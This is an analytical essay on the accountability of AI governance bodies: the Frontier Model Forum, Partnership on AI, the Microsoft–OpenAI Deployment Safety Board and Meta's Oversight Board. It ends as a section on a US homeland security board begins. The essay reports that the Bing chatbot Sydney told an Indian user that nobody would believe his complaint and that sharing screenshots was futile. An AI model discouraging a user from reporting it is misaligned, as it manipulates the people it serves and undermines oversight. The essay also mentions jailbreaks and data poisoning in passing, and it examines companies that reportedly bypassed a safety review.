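When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, it said it would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a diversity of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In September 2024, the Forum still wrote on its *Our mission* page that a global board with leaders from academia and civil society "will" inform its work. By September 2026, it had dropped the advisory board from that page, leaving only the executive director and the companies' operating board.

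The deletion leaves open whether any advisers ever met, but the Forum no longer mentions the board when it describes its governance. A civil society group that wanted to influence the Forum would therefore have no obvious seat to ask for.

The launch announcement also promised to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks". Evidence of contact with government is easy to find. Meserole has testified to Congress, and the US standards agency NIST hosts the slides of the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*. There is much less evidence of consultation with civil society. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports no such consultation, and lists extra channels to governments and "relevant stakeholders" among the things the Forum hopes to build as needed.

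### What the companies share

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, where someone corrupts the material a model learns from;
- threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- worrying capabilities, such as helping people develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

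By February 2026, the Forum had reported that members shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. It did not say how often they shared anything or give an example of a safeguard a company changed as a result.

Outsiders can read the Forum's issue briefs and general descriptions of the agreement. But a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that they cannot read the agreement itself. They therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

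The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from reporting to a regulator. Its slides describe incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after something goes wrong. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes voluntary briefings to government, which may be informal and depend on what both sides agree is useful. An authority that receives a mandatory report can demand an explanation and perhaps impose a penalty, but a rival company that hears about a jailbreak can fix its own model and has little standing to ask why the first company released a vulnerable one.

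### Whether either body has changed a decision

In 2025, the Partnership produced three reports on AI agents, guidance on involving the people whom AI affects, and an analysis of case studies from 18 organisations that support its framework for AI-generated media. It also created the SAIGE Council, a group of outside experts who advise it on the quality and independence of its work.

In 2026 the Partnership on AI announced two tools for assessing whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy. In a press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, says the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof", by which she means a verified baseline of good practice. This is a notable admission from an organisation that has published guidance for ten years, and it is fairly close to what Access Now had said.

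The Forum published briefs in 2025 on risk thresholds and how to report biological safety tests. Its May 2026 brief covers information sharing and incident response. Meserole also told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

Neither the Partnership's 2025 annual report nor the Forum's February 2026 update names a release that a developer delayed, altered or withdrew because of the organization's work. In the Partnership's case studies, companies describe their own practices, which they may have adopted without the Partnership.

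In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting distillation, in which rivals copy their models by training on the outputs. The report comes from Armbruster Brand's *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post relaying a Bloomberg story, so it deserves some caution. Meserole argues that distillation is a safety problem because the copies keep dangerous capabilities but lose the safeguards. It is also a commercial problem for all three companies, so their cooperation is little evidence of what they would do if safety cost them money.

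### The case for bodies that don't police anyone

Defenders can reasonably object that neither organisation set out to police its members. The four goals in Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* are to develop best practices, improve public understanding, provide a place for discussion, and encourage socially beneficial uses of AI. It would therefore be unfair to judge the Partnership by how many releases it stopped.

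The Forum's defence is stronger, because competitors often can't exchange this information without help. Their lawyers worry about antitrust law and intellectual property, and publishing a jailbreak could help attackers. The commenter who noted the agreement's secrecy also thinks companies could use a private channel to share safety research that they would never publish. Punishing members for what they disclosed would probably make them disclose less.

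This argument works for the sharing of jailbreaks but less well for the advisory board, which the Forum promised and which could have discussed priorities without seeing anything sensitive. The Partnership has also sometimes described itself less modestly. In the *Annual Report 2025*, Finlay calls it a trusted source for "industry and policy guidance and accountability", but nothing in its tenets makes it the kind of forum that Bovens thinks accountability requires.

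### The six questions

| Question | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it and who pays? | Equal numbers from companies and nonprofits; companies gave 53% of revenue in 2025 | Representatives of six companies, which pay all the fees |
| What may it see? | What members choose to contribute | Security information that members share voluntarily |
| What may it decide? | Its own strategy, guidance and membership | Its own strategy, research and membership |
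| Who can ignore or dissolve it? | Members can ignore its guidance or leave | Members can withhold information, leave or stop paying |
| To whom does it answer? | Its board and its funders | Its member companies |
| Who else has the same task? | The Forum, on best practices for frontier models | The Partnership, on best practices for frontier models |

Companies would find it harder to close the Partnership than the Forum. If every corporate donor left, the Partnership would lose about half its income but could continue as a smaller charity, while the Forum would have no members or money. The Partnership therefore has more freedom to criticise developers, although they could ignore the criticism.

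The Forum could make its work easier to judge without revealing secrets. It could publish the number of vulnerabilities that members shared each year, how many the recipients found in their own models, and how long the fixes took. An outside auditor could check the figures.

The two bodies also share many members. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both, while Anthropic belongs to the Forum but does not appear on the Partnership's 2025 list. A developer can therefore take a worrying test result to the Forum, which was set up to receive such results but has no seats for rights groups, so only other developers will see it. The developer can still discuss general principles with rights groups at the Partnership, where it has no obligation to bring the result.

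## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a shared Deployment Safety Board to decide whether a particular model is ready for release, which neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum does. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had cleared it. The board was joint only between the two companies, with no seats for governments or civil society.

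### Thresholds and reviews

Microsoft (2023) described the board in an October statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably covers adding the model to a product such as Bing.

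For each review, staff wrote up how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. This is slightly circular, because a model is reviewed only if someone has already estimated that its abilities cross a threshold. If the estimate is too low, the model misses the review meant to discover its abilities.

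Microsoft said the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also later reviewed each product itself, because it could add safeguards at that stage and measure whether they worked. This second review was useful, but Microsoft took part in both reviews, so one mistaken assumption at the company could weaken both.

Microsoft's description of the board does not say what the thresholds are, who the members are, how they vote or what happens if a review is skipped. It also mentions only reviews, never approvals. Former OpenAI employees and journalists, however, say Microsoft needed the board's clearance, which would have given the board the authority to stop a deployment, at least on paper.

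### What Microsoft tested in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, an Indian user named Gupta complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. In replies that Fortune (2023) reprinted, Sydney told Gupta that nobody would listen to or believe a complaint. When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, Sydney called the idea futile.

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, and Sydney soon unsettled Kevin Roose of the New York Times in a similar way. Microsoft then said that its tests in India had used "earlier models" dating from late 2020. Semafor criticised the company for not initially disclosing the tests or what it might have learned from them. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023), a period that covered the preview but not the earlier tests in India.

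Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, made a more serious allegation that June in a New York Times article that NZ Herald republished. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft tested it without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

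Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement eight months earlier that the board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. Perhaps the companies reorganised the board in between and kept its procedures.

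Two later investigations also covered the test. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal carried out one, and the blogger thezvi summarises her findings in *OpenAI #12*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz carried out the other for the New Yorker, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered its publication in April 2026. The passage on India is among the extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

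The test also came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The Indian outlet Madhyamam gives another version in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

| Account | What Microsoft tested in India | What happened to the review |
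|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in the New York Times | A version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4 | Microsoft did not get approval before the test |
| Shaw, for Microsoft | No OpenAI model | A predecessor board approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023 |
| Hagey, as thezvi summarises her | GPT-4, in the form of Sydney | The safety board had not approved the test |
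| Farrow and Marantz, as thezvi quotes them | An early version of ChatGPT | Microsoft did not complete a required review |
| Campbell, in court | A version of GPT-4, through Bing | Microsoft deployed it before the board had evaluated it |
| Madhyamam | GPT-4, through Bing | Microsoft bypassed the board, and OpenAI had advised against the test |

Everyone in the table except Shaw thinks Microsoft used an OpenAI model and skipped the review. These accounts aren't fully independent, since most seem to trace back to people who worked at OpenAI around the same time, but Campbell gave hers in court. The New Yorker may be using "ChatGPT" loosely for a chatbot built on GPT-4. The difference could matter if the thresholds applied to one model and not another, but Farrow and Marantz describe the review as required.

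Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft has now confirmed testing GPT-4 in India. Such a confirmation would establish which model was tested, but the article doesn't quote or date a company statement. The newspaper also says OpenAI advised against the test, but it may have confused the India test with the later Bing launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about that launch.

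### How much harm the test did

Campbell testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, with safety processes that everyone would reliably follow. This seems the best reason to care about the episode, because a company that skips a review of a weak model has no obvious reason to wait for a review of the next one.

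thezvi sees a more lasting harm. Descriptions of Sydney's behaviour ended up in the text that companies use to train later models, and he thinks this plausibly affected all of them. The effect is hard to measure, and the public launch in February 2023 probably produced much more writing about Sydney than the Indian test did.

After Roose's encounter, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. People do use chatbots in ways that testers don't expect, but Gupta complained more than two months before the preview opened, so the Indian test had already exposed the problem outside the lab. A review before the wider launch would have been the natural time to examine complaints from India and check whether the behaviour had stopped.

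In its statement to the UK government, Microsoft used the Bing launch as an example of careful risk management. Its account of the launch described many rounds of testing before the preview, a gradual release, and limits on conversation length, but did not mention India.

### Who knew, and how the directors found out

OpenAI's nonprofit directors, who were supposed to oversee its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned about the India incident by chance. According to the New Yorker extracts in thezvi, an employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

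Microsoft ran the test, and at least some OpenAI employees knew about it. The safety board found out at some point, if Kokotajlo is right. Altman's role is less clear. thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test, while the New Yorker passage says only that he neglected to mention it to the directors. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman agreed to the test, OpenAI helped bypass its own board. If he learned of it afterwards, Microsoft wronged OpenAI, but he still did not tell the directors.

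David Schizer, an expert witness at Musk's trial, testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors must oversee the managers and make sure they fulfil the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). One of the directors' most important responsibilities is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. They could hardly evaluate Altman's handling of the breach while they depended on him to tell them about it.

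OpenAI's public replies have mostly been general. When Kokotajlo spoke out in 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI. Even if true, that comparison doesn't answer her criticism of the Indian test.

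The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing the charity", so the verdict does not settle what Microsoft tested in India or who approved it.

### The dispute over GPT-4's features

The directors had a separate problem with what Altman told them about the safety board's decisions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book about OpenAI, reports that in winter 2022 he said the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert from Georgetown University, later found that it had approved only one.

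Altman allegedly misreported the results of reviews to the people supervising him, whereas the India complaint was that Microsoft skipped the review. Toner could catch the misreporting by comparing his claim with the safety board's approvals, but she would not have learned that way about a test that never came before the safety board.

Her finding is also the best evidence that the safety board didn't approve every request automatically. If it had, all three enhancements would have been approved, not just one. The board may have refused the other two, asked for more work, or not yet considered them. Only a refusal would show that it used a veto, but even a delay would mean that a company had to wait for its decision.

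A later dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the update did not need joint review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer.

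Treating the update as a minor change may well have been reasonable, but the case shows how much power lies in deciding whether a threshold applies. A manager who can say that a release falls outside the board's mandate doesn't need to argue with the board about safety. The companies could have let the board itself decide which updates to review, though it would then have spent a little time on trivial ones.

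In her first long interview after the firing, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). Murati testified by video at the trial that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). OpenAI has argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor, which might explain why Musk sued. But the disputes over GPT-4 arose well before the trial, and Toner and Hagey had described their concerns independently of Musk.

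### Why Microsoft had little reason to wait

If the board's approval was necessary, each company could in effect veto the other's releases. But no account mentions a fine, a loss of access to models, or any other penalty for going ahead without approval.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let W be what a company loses by waiting for a review, such as several weeks of feedback from users. Let p be the chance that its partner discovers a skipped review, and F the penalty if it does. Waiting makes financial sense only if

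pF > W

If F is zero, the left side is zero even when discovery is certain, so better monitoring alone would not have helped. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, but Kokotajlo's allegation appeared in June 2024, more than a year after Microsoft launched the chatbot worldwide. A company racing to release a product first would probably not worry much about a newspaper article that far off.

OpenAI was also badly placed to impose a penalty. It developed its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft controlled Bing. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on documents describing a huge new investment by Microsoft, in return for which OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid the capital and more. The nonprofit's directors remained legally in charge, but a company in that position would be reluctant to cut off its main backer's access to a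 model.

The timing of Microsoft's investment made an objection even harder. Microsoft announced it between the reported test in India and the Bing preview, when a safety board worried about Sydney might have asked for a delay. To object, OpenAI's representatives would have had to oppose their financier's most important product launch within weeks of the deal, though nobody has shown that the money influenced the board.

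Microsoft had gained leverage over OpenAI in earlier negotiations too. According to the New Yorker extracts, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to preserve a promise in its charter that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with another project and help it. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, he found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. When Amodei confronted him, Altman reportedly denied it existed. Amodei read the provision aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm this to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange.

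OpenAI's directors could punish Altman for allegedly failing to report that Microsoft had been accused of bypassing the safety board, but they could not punish Microsoft. Hagey's account of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 includes the India test and the disputed approvals among the grievances. thezvi concludes from her account that the main cause was Altman's conduct as a manager rather than a disagreement over AI safety. Microsoft, the lead investor, joined staff in pressing for his return and helped reinstate him.

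The directors might have managed better with smaller powers that they could use sooner. For example, the founding agreement could have required the safety board to tell them directly about any skipped review, and let OpenAI withhold the next model until Microsoft explained the lapse. Technical controls would have been stronger still. If Microsoft's servers could not run a new model until someone at each company had entered an approval, a breach would have required tampering with the system rather than just ignoring a colleague. But Microsoft owned the servers, so OpenAI or an outside auditor would have needed a way to check that the control worked.

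### Whether the board still exists

The board's current status is uncertain. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and the New York Times still referred to the board in June 2024. Microsoft or OpenAI could clarify this by naming the last model the board reviewed, without revealing technical secrets.

OpenAI's directors set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 to advise them on the risks of powerful AI, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. GZERO Media does not describe the committee as a replacement for the joint board, and it would be a poor one because it has no evident authority over what Microsoft adds to Bing. Microsoft could continue its separate product review without the joint board, since that review doesn't depend on OpenAI's consent, but Microsoft would then be reviewing its own products.

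The nonprofit directors are also less separate from the business than they were in 2022. OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26 per cent stake. According to the New Yorker extracts, all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. If an employee privately reported another breach to a foundation director today, that director would probably also owe duties to the company, which would stand to lose if the director acted on the report.

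## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed body that a technology company has created to review its own decisions. It decides whether individual posts should stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has agreed to obey its rulings. Some of its members now recommend its design to AI companies. The board is not fully joint, because its members are outside experts who serve as individuals, and neither Meta nor any government has a seat.

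### Charter, trust and members

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018, while facing criticism over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved users' personal data, and over its failure to deal with hate speech during the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020 and began publishing decisions in January 2021. The board's charter makes its rulings on individual posts binding on Meta, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years.

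Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't withdraw money it has committed if it dislikes a decision. Members serve fixed terms under their own leadership.

Meta chose many of the board's first members, but the board now recruits its own, as a founding member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The 21 members come from every continent, but the founding member, a lawyer, wants fewer lawyers and more people from outside North America and Europe.

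### How a case reaches the board

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. Members then examine whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's policies, values and human rights commitments (Oversight Board, 2024).

In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a board member and constitutional lawyer at New York University, compares the board's review to a court's review of legislation. The board first asks whether Meta correctly applied its published content rules, the Community Standards, which play the part of statutes. It then asks whether the rule itself is compatible with international human rights law. A rule might fail because it gives users too little notice of what it forbids, or because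 it restricts speech out of proportion to its purpose.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of ruling. Standard decisions receive most of the detailed work and come with recommendations. Expedited decisions deal with urgent situations and take up to 30 days. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the board selected the case. Meta must carry out all three types unless doing so could break the law.

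Recommendations have much less force. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly, but it may decline to follow them. The board also publishes advisory opinions on broader policy questions, which don't bind Meta either.

In a 2024 case, the board ordered Meta to remove a Polish post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, using a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag and a coded caption. Yoshino thinks anyone who had looked at the post properly would have removed it under Meta's existing rules. The board also asked Meta to get better at catching hateful messages in images. That request could affect far more posts than the ruling did, but Meta was free to decline it.

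### What the board has decided and what Meta has done

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions, or about three a month, and more than 300 recommendations. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside Meta, guesses that the board takes perhaps one case in 100,000.

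Yoshino says Meta has always obeyed the binding rulings. Outsiders can often check this because the rulings are public. The riskiest order came in June 2023, when the board told Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. Yoshino and his colleagues feared that Hun Sen would expel Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta disagreed with the board's reading of the speech but removed the video.

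The share of rulings that go against Meta is a poor measure of the company's accuracy. The board looks for difficult or important cases, and its summary decisions concern mistakes that Meta has already conceded.

Implemented recommendations are harder to count than rulings because "implemented" can mean several things. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* define it differently.

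| Source | Recommendations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report | 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does | 74% |
| Oversight Board, five-year review | More than 300 | Implemented | 75% |
| Yoshino and Lemos | More than 300 | Adopted in whole or in part | About 75% |
| Meta | 326 | Meta has committed to implementing it or exploring whether it can | 80% |

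The annual report's definition includes things Meta was already doing, which the recommendations did not change, and work in progress, which may never be finished. The share of recommendations that caused a change is therefore probably below three-quarters, though the board has its own data team to check Meta's claims.

Some of the changes were substantial. Meta now tells users which rule a removed post allegedly broke. It also agreed to allow a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, and Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the accounts the board measured. Yoshino joined the board mainly interested in its binding powers, but now believes its recommendations have had more effect.

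Meta has left other requests unmet for years. In its first decisions, the board complained that Meta's rules on dangerous organisations were too vague, and it was still finding fault with them in 2025. Meta has also not published the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement.

The board can press Meta on a problem only after learning about it. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave posts by influential users extra reviews before removing them, and some harmful posts stayed up for days as a result. The public learned of the programme from a whistleblower. The board then investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it had cut the time to resolve most of these reviews by 96 per cent.

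### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the US and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill or referring to women as household objects, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Zuckerberg said the old system made too many mistakes and censored too much, but Meta gave no examples or error rates.

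Three months later, the board accused Meta of acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations alongside a group of case decisions. It could not suspend the new rules during its review or make Meta restore the old ones.

The change also affected what the board could do in later cases. Yoshino says the Polish post broke the rules on transgender people that Meta had "at the time". If Meta permits more, the board will find fewer violations in the first step of its review. Human rights law gives the board a second basis for ordering Meta to remove a post, as it did with Hun Sen's video, but each order covers only one of the billions of posts that a new rule applies to.

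Meta did consult the board about the next stage, expanding Community Notes beyond the US, and the board accepted the request for advice, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta asked which factors to weigh in each country, a narrower question than whether to give up professional fact-checking. By September 2026 Meta planned to test the system in 16 more countries, and the board was still warning about the risks, according to *Meta* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

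The implementation rate can stay high despite a defeat of this size, because Meta can accept dozens of recommendations it finds convenient and reject the few that matter most to the board. Many of the board's recommendations ask Meta to remove fewer posts, which suited the company in 2025. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) emphasised the board's help in reducing over-enforcement.

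The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but its policy recommendations are only advisory. In September 2026, the board ordered Meta to remove a faked video of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees, as the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* explains. The board also criticized Meta's rules on AI deepfakes, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, but Meta can decide whether to improve them.

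### A second route for users in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets users take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Much like the Oversight Board, it judges posts against the platform's own policies and with reference to human rights. A European user whose Facebook post Meta has removed may therefore have two places to complain.

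| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases | The ones it selects | Every eligible dispute |
| Decisions | More than 200 since January 2021 | More than 10,200 in a year |
| Force | Binding for the post | Not binding |
| Wider policy | Makes recommendations that Meta must answer | Decides individual disputes only |

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and roughly four-fifths of those concerned Meta's platforms. The centre saw the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of the cases it decided, and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of those. This is better evidence of how often platforms make mistakes than anything in the Oversight Board's record, although people who file disputes probably have stronger complaints than the average user.

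In the other 72 per cent of decisions, the platform did not provide the content, and the centre found for the user by default. The decisions aren't binding, so a platform can withhold the post, lose the case and ignore the ruling. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the merits of disputes from three civil society groups, most of which found that the platforms should remove hate speech. It knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. The law requires platforms to engage in good faith, and the centre is still pressing them to say whether they implement its decisions at all.

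Overlap does little harm here because users choose which body to go to, so Meta can't pick the more lenient one. The centre reviews thousands of disputes but can't enforce its decisions. The board can, but it reviews very few, so it could use the centre's figures to choose cases. For example, the centre disagreed with platforms in 70 per cent of the cases where they had left up posts that users reported as hate speech.

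Account suspensions would be a good place to start. The board planned to pilot reviews of them in 2026, and Meta has promised to answer the board's questions about cases. A few binding rulings could establish what evidence Meta must keep when it bans someone, which would help with the thousands of disputes the centre can't examine.

### Meta's money

An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but does not oblige Meta to add more. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. At three decisions a month, that is roughly $800,000 per decision, although the money also pays for recommendations, advisory opinions and monitoring.

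By April 2026 Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and planned further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. In May the board announced another $13 million to keep it running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. This is less than half of what the board received per year at the earlier rate.

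Platformer attributes the cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressures, and nobody has shown that Meta was punishing the board for its criticism in 2025. But members know that their funder is considering whether to continue. The Oversight Board reports in *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* that its co-chairs have joined the managers of the company that runs the board to bring strategy, budget and operations together. This moves people who judge Meta closer to the budget. One co-chair announced the new funding. Carozza writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations.

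Working for other clients would make the board less dependent on Meta, but it would require changes to the board's legal documents (Quartz, 2026). GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that Meta had so far declined to proceed. Meta can therefore reduce the board's income while preventing it from earning money elsewhere, which gives the company more power over the board than the word "irrevocable" suggests.

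When Yoshino approached other companies, they turned him down. He thinks they saw the board as belonging to Meta and did not want a competitor to take the credit. They could also read its published decisions for free. Other platforms gave Klonick a simpler explanation, that their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's.

### Why members recommend the model for AI

Yoshino and his fellow member Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, accept that AI needs legislation but think it will arrive too slowly to be enough. They want AI companies to set up bodies that make some binding decisions, publish their reasons, and apply standards that the company can't change at will. Members would have fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The bodies would also have a duty to act, which seems especially valuable given the earlier analysis of overlapping overseers.

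They compare the Oversight Board with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, giving the trust more direct power over the company than the Oversight Board has ever had over Meta. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override some of the trust's decisions.

Suzanne Nossel, another member, makes a related complaint about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she describes the 80-page document as being about "vibes, not rights". According to Yoshino and Lemos, she objects that it has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. A user who thinks Claude has violated the constitution can complain to Anthropic but, unlike a Facebook user, can't appeal to an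 outside body.

These members have an interest in the argument, since the board wants to advise AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos offer Meta's Community Standards as an example of rules that could bind a company, but Meta loosened those rules in January 2025. International human rights law is a better example, because Meta can't rewrite it.

Critics also worry that a private board makes a company look accountable and so discourages regulation. Yoshino shared this worry before he joined, and did not want to become a "heat shield" for Meta. He says he has seen no evidence that the board slowed the Digital Services Act or any other law. He also thinks the fair comparison is with having no board, and that even a narrow view into Meta is more than any other outsider gets. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the board, but a weaker argument for AI companies to copy it, because they could choose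 a stronger design from the start.

### From reviewing posts to stopping a model

The best evidence that the board works is that Meta obeys its binding rulings. But most of those rulings cost Meta almost nothing, and even the Hun Sen order put only one country's market at risk. An AI developer could lose a large share of its expected revenue and its lead over competitors if a board ruled against its new flagship model, so it might defy that ruling even after obeying 200 inexpensive ones.

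Reviewing models before release would also require a different way of starting cases. Users can appeal the removal of a post because they know it happened, but people outside the developer can't appeal the release of a model they haven't heard of. The developer would have to submit every model above some threshold, and someone independent would need to check that it had done so. Microsoft and OpenAI had such thresholds for their joint board, but Microsoft still reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the required review.

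Meta's decision about a post stands while the Oversight Board deliberates, so delay mostly hurts the user or the people the post targets. If an AI developer had to wait for approval before releasing a model, delay would hurt the developer, which would have good reason to hand over documents quickly. The founding member writing for Just Security thinks a body that responds to individual cases only after harm has occurred is "structurally too slow for AI". A 30-day review before release could be fast enough, but the same review afterwards might be useless if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone could have copied them by then.

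Meta's users publish billions of posts a day, so the board can review only a tiny sample and hope that Meta applies the lessons to other posts. The leading AI developers, by contrast, release few enough major models that a well-staffed joint board could examine all of them.

A similar board for frontier AI would need different people, though. A panel of lawyers and journalists can read a post and argue about what it means, but they can't tell how dangerous a model is by reading its answers. Without technical staff who have deep access to the model, the board would depend on the developer's own tests. Human rights law would also be less useful, because it has detailed principles about when to restrict speech but no standard for how much hacking ability is too much for a public release.

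The duty to respond in public would probably transfer best to AI developers, if the deadline changed. Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation. An AI developer could instead be required to publish its answer to the board's objections before releasing the model, so that customers, regulators and its own employees could read both sides while there was still time to stop the release.

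## The US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board

The US Department of Homeland Security announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. It was the closest of these bodies to a fully joint board because developers, government and civil society all had seats. However, it could only give advice, mainly about how airlines, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure should use AI, and it lost all its members within nine months.

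### Members and mandate

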